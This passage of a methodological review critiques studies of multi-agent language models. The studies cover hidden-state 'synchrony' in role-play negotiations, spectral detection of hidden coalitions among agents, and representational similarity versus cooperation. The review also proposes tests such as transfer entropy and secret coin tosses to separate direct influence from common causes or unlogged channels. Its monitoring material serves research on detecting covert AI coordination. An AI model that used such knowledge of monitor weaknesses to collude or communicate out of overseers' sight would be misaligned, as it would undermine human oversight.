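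The conversations took place in *SOTOPIA*, a role-play environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built from 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Each scenario comes with five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks. In one scenario, a seller offers a leather loveseat for $50. The buyer's private target is $46 and the seller's is $26.50. According to *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), an agent's prompt contains the scenario, its own profile and goal, the visible part of its partner's profile and the conversation so far.

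Zhang and colleagues ran the 450 tasks with three random seeds and capped each conversation at eight turns. They used 6,500 samples for every pair of models. Each sample contains model A's hidden states just before A writes a message and model B's hidden states just before B replies.

### From hidden states to a score

They computed the score as follows:

1. Record the hidden state in every layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything.
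2. Choose one layer of A and one layer of B. Fit an affine map, ŷ = xW + b, that predicts B's hidden state y from A's hidden state x. The fitting method, ridge regression, minimises the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights. It uses 80% of the samples.
3. On the other 20%, compute R² = 1 − (squared error of the map) / (squared error of always predicting the mean). Perfect predictions give 1, and predictions worse than the mean give a negative value.
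4. Repeat for every combination of layers. For each layer of A, keep only the layer of B with the highest R².
5. Set any remaining negative values to zero and average over A's layers.
6. Do the same with B's states as the source and A's next states as the target, then average the two directions.

A small example shows what steps 4 and 5 do. Suppose each model has three layers, with these values of R²:

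| | B's layer 1 | B's layer 2 | B's layer 3 | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's layer 1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −2.0 | 0.1 |
| A's layer 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| A's layer 3 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −3.0 | 0 |

The score from A to B is (0.1 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.23. The average of all nine values is −0.58, and six of the nine maps predict worse than the mean.

Step 4 keeps only the best target layer, so a high score can depend on a single layer of B that is easy to predict. The researchers justify this by noting that synchrony between brains also appears in particular regions. They select the best layer on the test data, which biases the score upwards, though probably not by much, since neighbouring layers tend to behave alike.

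Setting negative values to zero hides how badly a map fails. When the researchers kept the negative values, the scores became much lower and so erratic that they cut the plot off at −30. Values like these are a sign of overfitting. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a map from it needs 4,096 weights for each number it predicts, and it has only 5,200 training samples. In ordinary regression with normally distributed data and no penalty, the error on new samples would be about

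(n − 2) / (n − p − 2) = 5,198 / 1,102 ≈ 4.7

times the error of the best possible linear map, where n is the number of training samples and p the number of predictors. If the best possible map had an R² of 0.9, the fitted map would reach about 0.53. If the best possible R² fell to 0.8, the fitted map would reach only 0.06. A modest fall in predictability can therefore look like a collapse. The ridge penalty softens this, and in a pilot the researchers found little improvement beyond 6,500 samples, so the real distortion is probably milder than in this calculation.

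An affine map, like the separate weights for each mouse, can link two models that encode the same content very differently. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses linear maps to move directions from one model to another, and includes a similar caution that a successful transfer does not test whether the two representations are identical.

### Identical copies with a lower score

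Zhang and colleagues give exact scores for three pairs, along with the results of two checks:

| Pair | Standard method | No pair of characters in both training and test data | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.2 with itself | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Mistral v0.2 with Llama-3-8B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-8B with itself | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Two copies of Mistral v0.2 have the same geometry of concepts, but they score lower than Mistral v0.2 paired with Llama-3-8B, a different company's network. The score therefore does not measure how similar two networks are.

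The first check was for memorisation. Some pairs of characters appear in several scenarios, so a map could be tested on pairs it was trained on. Preventing this barely changed the scores. But the check did not keep the training and test scenarios separate. Each scenario appears with five pairs of characters and 80% of the data is for training, so nearly every test scenario would also occur in the training data with other characters.

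R² compares the map's predictions with the average over all conversations, so a map can score above zero by recognising only the scenario. For example, it could learn that when A's state indicates a loveseat sale, B's state will be near its usual value for loveseat sales. If differences between scenarios accounted for 40% of the variance in B's states, such a map would reach an R² of 0.4. Testing the map on scenarios absent from training would show how much the scores depend on recognising the scenario.

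In the second check, a nonlinear map did slightly better for two pairs and much worse for the third. The researchers take this as support for the simpler affine map. However, their nonlinear map was not more flexible in every respect, because it passed everything through a 512-unit bottleneck that the affine map does not have.

### A passive reader and later turns

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the score depends on interaction. In the first, they predicted B's hidden states from those of a passive version of A, which read the background and the conversation from a normal run but received no instructions to respond and wrote nothing. In the second, they paired A's hidden states with B's from one or more turns later than usual.

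They report that the score fell significantly with the passive reader and collapsed with later turns. They plot both effects but don't give their sizes in numbers. In their example pair, Mistral v0.3 predicting Llama-3-8B, many layer combinations had a negative R² under the controls. They conclude that synchrony requires both social engagement and the right timing, and that shared context or similar networks cannot explain it.

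The second control rules out the simplest alternative, that the scenario and the characters alone produce the score. Both stay the same throughout a conversation, so if they were the only source, pairing A with a later B should hardly lower the score. Part of the score must come from things that change from turn to turn. The most obvious of these is the transcript, which both models read.

### The transcript in both prompts

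A's prompt contains every message so far, and B's prompt, when it replies, contains the same messages plus the one A has just written. The prompts otherwise differ only in the agents' profiles and goals. A large part of the two inputs is therefore identical, and that part grows with every message, yet Zhang and colleagues argue that measures such as CKA do not apply to their data because the agents receive different inputs.

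Networks that read the same text can have hidden states related by an affine map, even if they never interact. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted a map from the final hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B to those of Llama-3-8B and used Llama's output layer to generate the words. The combination answered about 70% of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, roughly as many as Qwen did alone. The maps worked only for the last one or two layers, so Gorbett and Jana concluded that the models share an output space but not a way of reasoning. As they describe the test, however, it put the middle layers at a disadvantage by sending their mapped states straight to an output layer that normally receives final ones.

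A shared transcript would also explain why pairing A with a later turn of B lowers the score. In the standard pairing, B's prompt contains one message that A's does not. One turn later, it contains three: the message A is about to write, B's reply and A's next message. Predicting B's state from A's then means predicting the effect of more text that A has not seen, and overfitting would exaggerate the drop.

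The passive reader saw the same conversation as the active agent, so a lack of shared text cannot explain its lower score, but its prompt was different. The researchers recorded each hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote its first word, so that state depends only on the weights and the prompt. If another copy of A received the active agent's full prompt, including the instructions to respond, but was stopped before it wrote anything, its hidden state and score would match the active agent's, apart from tiny numerical differences. The active agent's higher score must therefore come from its prompt rather than from taking part.

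The researchers did not run this control with an identically instructed reader, which would have made the ambiguity clear. Instructions to respond may lead a model to consider its partner's emotions and intentions, as the researchers suppose, but they also give it a reply to prepare. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict features of a model's reply from its hidden states at the end of the prompt. The networks predicted the reply's length, the animal that would appear in a story, and the answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, all better than chance. The models tested included Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct.

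An active agent's hidden state contains information about the message it is about to write, which is the only message its partner will have read and it has not. Suppose the seller of a loveseat is about to lower the price to $44. The seller's hidden state may already encode a lower price, and the buyer's will encode it after reading the message. A passive reader has no reply to prepare, so its state may contain less of this information. The active agent's state could then predict its partner's state better simply because it contains information about the agent's own next message.

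Re-pairing would be another useful control, and the researchers ran every task with three seeds, so they could have done it. Scoring A's states from one run against B's from another run of the same task would show how much of the original 0.46 or 0.75 comes from the task. If the real pairs scored higher, the difference would depend on the particular conversation, but two bystanders who read that conversation could also score higher.

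Shared text could also explain why Zhang and colleagues found higher scores for characters in closer relationships, from strangers up to romantic partners, a pattern they compared with findings on human couples. The relationship determines what each agent can read. In the role-play environment, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, friends and romantic partners see each other's whole profile except for secrets, acquaintances see only basic facts such as name and occupation, and strangers see nothing. Characters who are close therefore have more text in common before anyone speaks. Giving strangers each other's full profiles would show whether closeness itself has any effect.

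### Synchrony and social performance

Zhang and colleagues also compared each pair's score with its performance in the role-plays. An OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the conversations on seven scales, such as whether the agents achieved their goals and behaved believably. Its ratings correlated with human ratings, with coefficients from 0.22 (for following social rules) to 0.60 (for achieving goals).

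Pairs with higher synchrony performed better in all three groups. The researchers noticed, however, that newer models had both higher synchrony and better performance, so general ability might explain the link. They therefore computed partial correlations, which measure the correlation that remains after removing what a third variable explains. They controlled for results on two benchmarks, IFEval for following instructions and MuSR for reasoning over long texts:

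| Group | Pairs | Correlation | Controlling for instruction following | Controlling for long-text reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 6 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mixed | 9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Llama | 6 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

The uncontrolled correlations do not depend much on choosing the single best target layer. They stayed above 0.7 when the researchers averaged over several of the best layers, up to all 32.

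A bigger problem is that each family's six pairs come from only three models. If each model contributes one fixed amount to the synchrony of any pair it joins and another to the pair's performance, the correlation across the six pairs is exactly the correlation across the three models. With three models and two unrelated, normally distributed properties, a correlation of at least 0.88 in either direction occurs 32% of the time, and one of at least 0.99 occurs 9% of the time. A standard test that treats the six pairs as independent would put these chances at about 2% and 0.02%. Real pairs probably lie somewhere between independence and fixed contributions. Among the three published scores, the mixed pair's 0.55 falls between the 0.46 and 0.75 that its two members reach with copies of themselves, as it would if each model made its own contribution.

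The researchers state that the relation remains positive and significant after the controls. All six partial correlations are positive, but they cannot all be significant. With six pairs and one control variable, a partial correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. After controlling for instruction following, the p-values are about 0.66 for the Llama correlation of 0.27 and about 0.10 for the Mistral correlation of 0.81. The mixed pairs' correlation of 0.71 is at the threshold for nine pairs. Even these calculations assume that the pairs are independent.

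Instruction following could plausibly explain the whole relation in the Llama family, but the fall from 0.99 to 0.27 does not prove that it does, because an estimate from six pairs is very imprecise. A model that loses track of its role or the required format writes erratic messages, which lower its rating and make its partner's next hidden state harder to predict. When the researchers later asked for a slightly more complicated format, they had to exclude four of the six models because those models' output was often broken.

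Some pairs of models may also work together better than others because of similarities that exist before they interact. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) covers 276 pairs of models in eight games. It measures the similarity of their hidden states on fixed texts, such as Wikipedia articles and maths problems, outside any interaction. More similar pairs cooperated better. In a word-guessing game, an increase in similarity from 0 to 1 was associated with 58% to 88% more correct guesses, depending on the texts. The link between similarity and cooperation persisted after the analysis separated out differences in performance between the models. Zhang and colleagues did not control for this kind of similarity. It cannot fully explain their scores, since two copies of Mistral v0.2 are as similar as networks can be and still reach only 0.46.

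### Reading the partner's emotions

Zhang and colleagues suggest that synchrony may reflect a form of theory of mind, in which one agent's hidden state represents its own emotions, beliefs and intentions, and the other agent forms a parallel representation as it reasons about them. They also suggest that each agent may predict how its partner's state will develop. Both ideas are forms of mutual prediction.

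To test them, the researchers ran further conversations with Mistral v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. Each agent had to begin its turn by naming one of eight emotions, such as joy or anger, and one of five types of action, such as a statement or a commitment. The researchers removed these labels from the history the partner saw. They then tried to use the partner's hidden states to recover the probabilities the agent had given each label.

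They could recover the partner's previous and next emotions significantly better than a baseline that always predicted the average probabilities, but they could recover its next action only slightly better than that baseline.

The agents could read each other's messages, though not each other's labels. An agent that chooses "anger" will probably write an angry message, so its partner's hidden state needs to encode only the tone of that message to predict the label. An ordinary sentiment classifier can detect that tone without taking part in the conversation. The baseline was also easier to beat because it ignored the scenario, and a quarrel produces more anger than a party. A stricter baseline would predict the labels from the visible conversation.

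The result for the partner's next emotion is better evidence of mutual prediction, because the partner has not yet written the message that will express it. But if an agent is about to insult its partner, its hidden state could predict the partner's anger only because it encodes the coming insult. The experiment also does not show that the agents use this information when they choose their words.

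Zhang and colleagues present theory of mind as a possible explanation, and they warn against reading their results as evidence of consciousness or human mental states. They write that only experiments with interventions can show whether synchrony has a causal role. Their own experiments varied the prompts and the pairing of the data but never altered a model's hidden states during a conversation.

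## Internal states compared with outputs in coalitions and joint brainstorming

Outputs are much easier to obtain than hidden states, so researchers want to know how well outputs can stand in for them. Two studies from 2026 measured both. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) looked for groups among agents and argue that hidden states can reveal groups that behaviour hides or misrepresents. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* compares the internal similarity of two language models with what they produce together.

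### Splitting a network of agents in two

Berg and colleagues define a coalition as a set of agents whose hidden states depend more on each other than on those of outsiders. This concerns activity that varies together, not the geometry of concepts. Their method has four steps:

1. Record every agent's hidden state over many episodes and estimate the mutual information M_ij between each pair of agents i and j.
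2. Treat the agents as points in a network and M_ij as the strength of the link between i and j. An agent's degree is the sum of its links.
3. Look for the split into two sides, A and B, with the lowest normalised cut, which is cut/vol(A) + cut/vol(B). Here cut is the total strength of the links between the sides, and vol is the sum of the degrees on one side. Dividing by vol discourages splits that merely isolate one weakly linked agent.
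4. Approximate the best split, because checking them all takes too long in a large network. Compute L = I − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix and D has the degrees on its diagonal. Find the eigenvector of L with the second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector. Agents with positive entries go on one side and agents with negative entries on the other.

Suppose four agents have these values of mutual information, in bits:

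| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Agent 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Every agent has a degree of 1, so L is I − M. Multiplying M by the vector (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 as the first entry, and the whole product is 0.2 times the vector. L therefore multiplies this vector by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has an eigenvalue of 0, and the other two eigenvalues are 1.6. The second-smallest eigenvalue is 0.8, so the method puts agents 1 and 2 on one side and agents 3 and 4 on the other. The normalised cut is 0.8/2 + 0.8/2 = 0.8. Pairing agent 1 with agent 3 would give 1.6, and isolating agent 1 would give 1.33.

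The ratio R is the average link strength within the two sides of the split divided by the average link strength between them, here 0.6/0.2 = 3. Φ_spectral is the share of the total mutual information that crosses the split, here 0.8/2.0 = 0.4.

The method returns a split even if there are no groups. If all six links were 0.4 bits, R would be 1 and any vector whose entries sum to zero could serve as the Fiedler vector, so tiny estimation errors would determine the split. Φ_spectral would be 0.67 for a split of two and two, and 0.5 for three and one. Bailey and Schneider (2026) introduced the statistic in *When Wholes Resist Decomposition* and saw this problem in simulations. When 50 oscillators moved in perfect unison, the statistic kept fluctuating although their relationship did not change. For uncoupled oscillators, it stayed at a moderate level instead of falling to zero, partly because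 each estimate used only ten time steps.

The network also contains only pairwise links, so it misses purely synergistic information. In the XOR example, all three links would be zero.

### Groups that receive the same targets

Berg and colleagues first tested the method on twelve agents, each a small network that learned by trial and error. The agents formed three groups of four, each containing two pairs. In every episode, an agent received its own identity, a target shared by its whole group and a target shared only by its pair. Each target had four possible values, and the agent chose one of four actions. It earned more when more of its group chose the same action, with a bonus of 0.5 if its pair matched.

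To estimate mutual information, the researchers recorded 150 episodes and sampled 8 of each agent's 32 hidden units. They sorted each unit's activity into eight equal-width ranges, calculated the mutual information between individual units, and averaged it over the 64 unit pairs for each pair of agents. This avoids estimation in high dimensions, but it misses information that only combinations of units carry. If all the ranges were well filled, the upward bias would be about 49/300 = 0.16 nats for every pair of agents. A constant bias does not create groups, but it pulls R towards 1. For example, true values of 0.06 within groups and 0.02 between them would give R = 3, but the bias would raise them to 0.22 and 0.18, which reduces R to 1.2.

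After 20,000 episodes of training, the first split separated one whole group from the other two in four of five runs. Further splits recovered all six pairs in every run.

The agents sent no messages and did not see each other's actions. Once training stops, an agent's hidden state depends only on its inputs, so two agents' hidden states can share no more information than their inputs do. If all target values are equally likely, that limit is 4 bits for the two members of a pair, 2 bits for other members of the same group and zero for agents in different groups. The pattern the method recovered was therefore already present in the inputs. Untrained networks also pass on some of their input, so they might show the same groups. Running the method before training would show how much of the pattern the agents learned.

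In a second experiment, two agents swapped groups after 10,000 episodes. Average reward dipped and then recovered, but each swapped agent's mutual information moved from its old group to its new one in all five runs. Berg and colleagues present this as a reorganisation that behaviour does not reveal. Average reward is a crude summary of behaviour and does not show the change, but comparing actions pair by pair should, because each swapped agent had to start matching its new group's actions for reward to recover.

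The pairs within groups are a better example of structure that is visible in hidden states but may not be visible in actions. By episode 5,000, all four members of a group chose the same action more than 95% of the time, so an agent's action matched its pair partner's at most slightly more often than it matched the rest of the group's. The hidden states still distinguished the pairs because they retained each pair's target, even though the target made little difference to the final choice.

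### A control with different inputs

Berg and colleagues then built a control in which agents behave alike without any contact, even during training. They gave each of three groups a fixed rule that turned eight numbers into one of four actions, and each agent learned its group's rule independently of the other agents. When given the same inputs, members of a group chose the same action 98.4% of the time.

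For the internal measure, however, the researchers gave each agent its own random inputs:

| | Same inputs for all agents | Separate inputs for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 98.4% agreement within groups, and clustering finds all three groups | Not reported, but the true mutual information is zero |
| Hidden states | Clear groups | No groups, R = 1.01 |

They conclude that behavioural monitoring would raise a false alarm here and that their method detects true information flow. The comparison does not support this, because it changes both the measure and the inputs, comparing actions under the same inputs with hidden states under separate inputs. Both measures find the groups when the inputs are the same, but neither can when the inputs are separate, since functions of independent variables are independent.

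The hidden states of the agents from the first experiment would also share no information if each agent received its own independent targets, however well the agents had learned to coordinate. The control therefore does not separate agents that trained together from agents that only learned the same rule. It does show how much common input matters, and Berg and colleagues warn that mutual information cannot distinguish interaction from common input.

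They also score how well each method recovers the three groups, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Clustering by actions scores 1.00, and splitting by hidden states scores 0.22. If the second score comes from a single two-way split, even perfectly separating one group from the other two would score only 0.52, so the gap in scores overstates the difference between the methods.

### Coalitions described in a prompt

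The language model tests used a single model, Qwen3-0.6B, and treated four names in its prompt as the agents. A typical prompt put Alice and Bob in Team Alpha and Carol and Dave in Team Beta. Berg and colleagues recorded the hidden state at each name in the 14th of 28 layers, across 200 differently worded prompts. They sampled 32 of the 1,024 units at each name and divided the values into eight ranges with equal numbers of observations.

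| Prompt | Result in five sets of prompts | R |
|---|---|---|
| Two named teams | Split matches the teams in 5 | 1.09 |
| One team of four | Split matches the same pairing in 1 | 1.00 |
| Two pairs that work together, no team names | Split matches the pairs in 5 | 1.08 |
| Team names that conflict with who works together | Split matches the team names in 5 | 1.15 |
| Two people work together, two work alone, no team names | Split matches this description in 5 | 1.19 |

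For the first row, the paper gives R as 1.086 in one place and 1.16 in another. Either way the contrast is small, but the split is very consistent. The total mutual information was similar in the last two rows (3.49 and 3.81) even though the splits differed, so the split adds information beyond the total. Bias probably makes up much of the totals, since with eight ranges and 200 prompts it is about 0.12 nats per pair of names. The average for prompts with one team of four was only 0.19, so if that is in nats, about two thirds of it could be bias.

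None of these are coalitions between systems. Alice and Bob have no weights, contexts or outputs of their own. Their "hidden states" are activations of one network at two places in one text, and the model passes information between those places whenever it processes text. Berg and colleagues acknowledge the difference and say the tests show only that the method can be applied to language models.

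The results have a simpler possible explanation, even if they are taken only as evidence of how one model represents teams. In the example prompts, teammates' names are next to each other. A model's state at one name may contain traces of the name just before it, which would link neighbouring names whether or not the model represented teams. The researchers varied which team came first and which names played which part, but teammates still appeared together. A sentence such as "Alice plays against Bob, with Carol on Alice's side" would test this explanation by putting opponents next to each other.

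Text order might also explain why team names overrode descriptions of who worked together. A model of this kind processes text from left to right, so if a prompt gives the teams first and the method uses the hidden states at each name's first mention, those states cannot contain information from the later descriptions.

### Brainstorming with a similar partner

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* studies partners that are separate networks. It pairs each of 23 open models, from eight families and with 1 to 72 billion parameters, with every other model and with itself. Its main score for internal similarity on fixed texts averages CKA over every combination of layers. Two identical copies therefore score below 1, since a network's early layers differ from its late ones. The highest score on Wikipedia text was 0.92, for Microsoft's phi-4 paired with itself.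 The lowest was 0.106, for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, so models from the same family are not always similar by this measure.

Four of the eight games tested cooperation. In the other four, which tested creativity, the models wrote a story about a girl and her dog, a biography of an imaginary historical figure, a haiku about a whale and a walnut tree, or a response on the best thing about a holiday. In these creative tasks, each model first brainstormed alone, then received both models' ideas and wrote its own final response.

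The researchers related similarity to results with a mixed-effects regression:

Y_ij = α + β × CKA_ij + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Y_ij is the result for models i and j, and β is the predicted change in Y_ij as similarity goes from 0 to 1. The terms u_i and v_j allow for models that tend to score high or low with any partner, and ε_ij is the remaining error.

Pairs with more similar internal states produced less varied work. The researchers sorted ten responses per pair into groups with distinct content and counted the groups. For haiku, β was −3.4, so the model predicts about 2.8 fewer distinct haiku for the most similar pair than for the least similar. β was −1.3 for biographies and a nonsignificant −0.3 for stories. Response quality showed no consistent trend.

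### Mutual information under a reference model

The study's other measure of novelty is a mutual information between two texts, J and S. J is the response a model writes after seeing both sets of ideas, and S is the response the same model writes from its own ideas alone. A separate reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supplies the probabilities:

I(J;S) = H(J) − H(J|S)

H(J) is the sum of −log p over the tokens of J, where p is the probability the reference model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. H(J|S) is the same sum when S is placed before J. If a joint haiku totals 60 nats on its own and 48 nats when the solo haiku comes first, the estimate is 12 nats. A high value means the solo response makes the joint one easier to predict, so the partner's ideas changed the response little.

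As with Goodall and colleagues' estimates for conversations, the result depends on how well the reference model predicts the texts, and it can be negative for a single pair. The trend remained when the researchers used the base version of the reference model and when they left out all pairs with Llama models.

Greater similarity was associated with higher mutual information in all four tasks. The effect was largest for haiku, with a coefficient of 1.310 (95% confidence interval 1.034 to 1.585). This corresponds to a predicted difference of about 1.07 between the least and most similar pairs.

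This quantity measures how much a model's joint response shares with its own solo response. The mutual information between the two partners' outputs is a different quantity and can move in the opposite direction. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-3B invented a Chinese scholar called Liang Shuwen, and Qwen2.5-14B invented an English botanist called Elara Myles. After reading both ideas, the smaller model wrote about Myles and copied whole paragraphs from its partner. Its biography depended almost completely on its partner's text, but would share little with a biography based on its own ideas, which would presumably have been about Liang.

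The haiku result probably arises because models with similar internals had similar training and so brainstorm similar ideas, which means a similar partner adds less that is new. The partner's text still influences the response, but towards something the model might have written anyway.

### From outputs back to similarity

To test whether internally similar models cooperate better just because they behave alike, the researchers added the gap between the two models' choices to the regression for three games. In the games about contributing to a shared pot and dividing a dollar, internal similarity still predicted earnings and the gap did not. In a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average of their numbers, the gap predicted the score and internal similarity no longer did (p = 0.178).

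However, the gap does not measure how much the players contribute. In the shared-pot game, each player contributes up to $100, the pot grows by 30%, and each player receives half. Two players who contribute everything each have $130 after the first round, and two who contribute nothing each have $100, but the gap is zero in both cases. The effect of internal similarity that remains after controlling for the gap might therefore still reflect how much the models contribute, which is the behaviour that matters most for earnings.

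An average trend across 276 pairs is also much weaker evidence about any one pair. In the word-guessing game, where one model guesses the other's secret word from a hint, the regression predicts

correct guesses out of 26 = 8.19 + 7.23 × similarity

for models with average tendencies. A pair that guesses 12 words correctly would then have a similarity of about 0.53. If both models are good at the game and together add two words with any partner, the same result implies a similarity of 0.25. An observer can only correct for this by watching each model play with many partners. Luck adds more uncertainty, because the number of correct guesses in one game would vary by about 2.5 words, equivalent to 0.35 on the similarity scale.

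For the creative tasks, the researchers ran another regression that controlled for whether the models were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) or differed in size. Similarity remained a significant predictor of mutual information, with a coefficient of 0.049. The text describes this as the change in mutual information, in standard deviations, between the lowest and highest similarity, but a figure caption implies that it is a fraction of mutual information's full range. Either way, an effect of about 5% of a standard deviation or of the range is too small for an observer to tell from one pair's writing whether the two models are internally similar.

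## Tests that separate shared representations from mutual prediction

A researcher who controls a conversation can change what one model knows and see what changes in the other. Suppose agents A and B design a poster together. A's private instructions name the client's favourite colour, red or blue, and at the end B chooses the poster's colour. If B's choice tends to match the client's favourite, B may be responding directly to A's messages. The match could also come from a common cause such as the same brief, from mutual prediction, or from an unlogged channel such as a shared file. A shared representation of colours would not give B any information about the client, but it might help B understand hints that another reader would miss.

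Several of these explanations can be true at once. The table shows what each one predicts if it alone is true, starting with the weakest test.

| Test | Direct response | Common cause | Mutual prediction | Unlogged channel | Shared representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure transfer entropy from A to B | Positive | Can be positive | Can be positive | Can be positive | Zero |
| Deliver A's messages one turn late | B reacts one turn later | No change | B anticipates A less well | No change | No change |
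| Set the colour by coin toss and tell only A | B follows it if the messages reveal it | B does not follow it | B follows it if the messages reveal it | B follows it even if the messages do not reveal it | B does not follow it |
| Repeat the coin-toss test among identical transcripts | No dependence | No dependence | No dependence | Dependence | No dependence |
| Add A's hidden state to an ideal forecast of B's next message from the transcript | No gain | Gain if the transcript omits the cause | No gain | Gain possible | No gain |
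| Give an isolated copy of B everything in B's log | Matches B | Matches B | Matches B | Falls short of B | Matches B |
| Give an equally able but different model the same log | Matches B | Matches B | May fall short | Falls short of B | May fall short |
| Compare hidden states on matched inputs | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Similarity above chance |
| Transplant A's colour direction into B | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | B's choice changes |

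### Semantic transfer entropy

Semantic transfer entropy, the measure that Goodall and colleagues applied to conversations about charity, requires only a transcript. For influence from A to B, it is

average of [ log p(B's next message | everything said so far) − log p(B's next message | everything except A's recent messages) ],

divided by the number of tokens in B's message. An outside language model supplies both probabilities. Goodall and colleagues do not delete A's messages for the second one. They block attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, between the message under test and A's messages. This keeps every token in its place, but some of A's content can still leak through B's earlier replies, which the model processed with A's messages in view.

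In a test of the measure on 3,000 artificial dialogues between characters who were either flexible or rigid in their thinking, flexible speakers had more influence on their partner's next message than rigid ones (0.52 against 0.46 bits per token). In 133 recorded counselling sessions, the estimated influence of therapist on client averaged 1.62 bits in low-quality sessions and 0.76 in high-quality ones, where therapists are supposed to follow the client's lead. Only 23 sessions were low-quality. Two other language models gave results in the same direction but with different absolute values. For the persuaders, one gave 2.61 bits per token, compared with 1.70 from the original model.

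The artificial dialogues also show that transfer entropy of about half a bit per token can arise even when only one system is present. GPT-5-nano wrote both characters of each dialogue in a single response.

The estimate also depends on how well the outside model predicts. If D₁ is the model's prediction error when it can see A's messages and D₀ its error when it cannot (both measured as divergence from the true probabilities), then

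estimate = true transfer entropy + D₀ − D₁.

Anything that makes the model predict badly without A's messages inflates the result. Goodall and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in a related measure of how much a premise in a student essay helps predict the claim it supports. The measure averaged 0.84 bits per token when they deleted text to make the comparison and 6.68 when they blocked attention instead. They attribute the difference to the greater length of the masked text and argue that transfer entropy avoids this problem because both of its conditions have the same length. But the conditions in the masked version, as they define it, also have the same length, so a constant effect of length should cancel there too.

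Blocking attention to a message may damage the model's predictions regardless of what the message says. Language models often direct a lot of attention to the first tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are, and predict poorly without them. If the persuaders usually spoke first, blocking their messages would do more damage than blocking the persuadees', which could account for part of the large gap between the two directions. The estimate for persuaders fell as the conversations went on, which fits this explanation because the opening eventually falls outside the 16-turn window. A researcher could check by replacing A's messages with messages from another conversation and blocking those, since any remaining measured influence would come from the method.

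Goodall and colleagues state that a causal reading requires stable statistics, an adequate language model and no hidden common cause. Bai makes a similar distinction for language models in general, treating their next-token prediction as Granger-style prediction without intervention.

### A joint effect credited to one source

Even a perfect estimate of transfer entropy can mislead. In the coin-toss example from James and colleagues, the transfer entropy from X to Y includes a bit that only X and Y together provide. In partial information decomposition, transfer entropy is the sum of the unique information from X, which is the only part attributable to X alone, and the synergy between X and Y.

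Their other example shows the opposite fault. X and Y are independent series of coin tosses, and a third series Z is 1 if their last values differ and 0 if they match. The transfer entropy from X to Z and from Y to Z is zero, although X and Y together determine Z. If the analyst also conditions on the other source, the transfer entropy from each is 1 bit, which makes 2 bits in total, but Z has only 1 bit of uncertainty.

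A conversation would have this synergy if one agent sent B a scrambled message and another sent the key. Intrinsic transfer entropy, which Ryan James and two colleagues proposed in 2017, excludes synergy. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation That Maintains Spiral Waves* (2017) uses it alongside ordinary transfer entropy and treats equal values as a sign of no synergy. Neither measure removes the effect of an unrecorded common cause.

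### Delays and coin tosses

B's words can trail A's by one turn either because B copies A or because a shared cue reaches B one turn after it reaches A. Transfer entropy cannot separate these cases, but changing the channel between the systems can. When the researcher delivers A's messages one turn later than usual, the correlation moves to a lag of two turns if B is copying A and stays at one if both are responding to the cue.

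Cutting the channel is a cruder test because, as Lowe and colleagues warn, unfamiliar silence alone can disrupt an agent. Plausible messages from another conversation are a better replacement than blank ones, but they can still confuse the agents, because A will respond to replies that make no sense to it.

The secret-bit test avoids this disruption. Before each conversation, the researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to write "red" or "blue" in A's private instructions. The toss is independent of any common brief, similar training or matching random seeds, so these cannot make B's choice depend on it. If B's choice depends on the toss over many conversations, information must have passed from A's instructions to B.

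Pooling all conversations can also hide an effect that depends jointly on the coin and B's private brief. Suppose half of B's briefs contain an instruction to use the client's favourite colour and half contain an instruction to avoid it. Over all conversations, B's choice will match the coin half the time, as it would if B had no information about the colour. The researcher must therefore test for dependence separately within each version of the brief.

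### Why the transcript hides what it carries

Let S be the coin toss, T the transcript up to B's choice, and B the choice itself. If A writes "the client likes red" and B chooses red, I(S;B) is 1 bit. But the transcript reveals S completely, so I(S;B|T) is zero. This zero means that the transcript accounts for everything B learned, not that the agents failed to communicate.

The same is true when A only hints at the colour. Let s be the toss and c be B's private context. Each of A's messages depends on s and the earlier messages, and each of B's depends on c and the earlier messages. The probability of a whole transcript t is the product of the probabilities of its messages, so it splits into two factors:

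p(t | s,c) = α(s,t) × β(c,t).

If s and c were independent before the conversation, then

p(s,c | t) = p(s) α(s,t) × p(c) β(c,t) / p(t).

This is a product of a function of s and a function of c, so s and c are still independent once the transcript is known. B's choice depends only on c, t and B's own random numbers, so I(S;B|T) = 0. This extends the earlier independence result from simultaneous outputs to a whole conversation.

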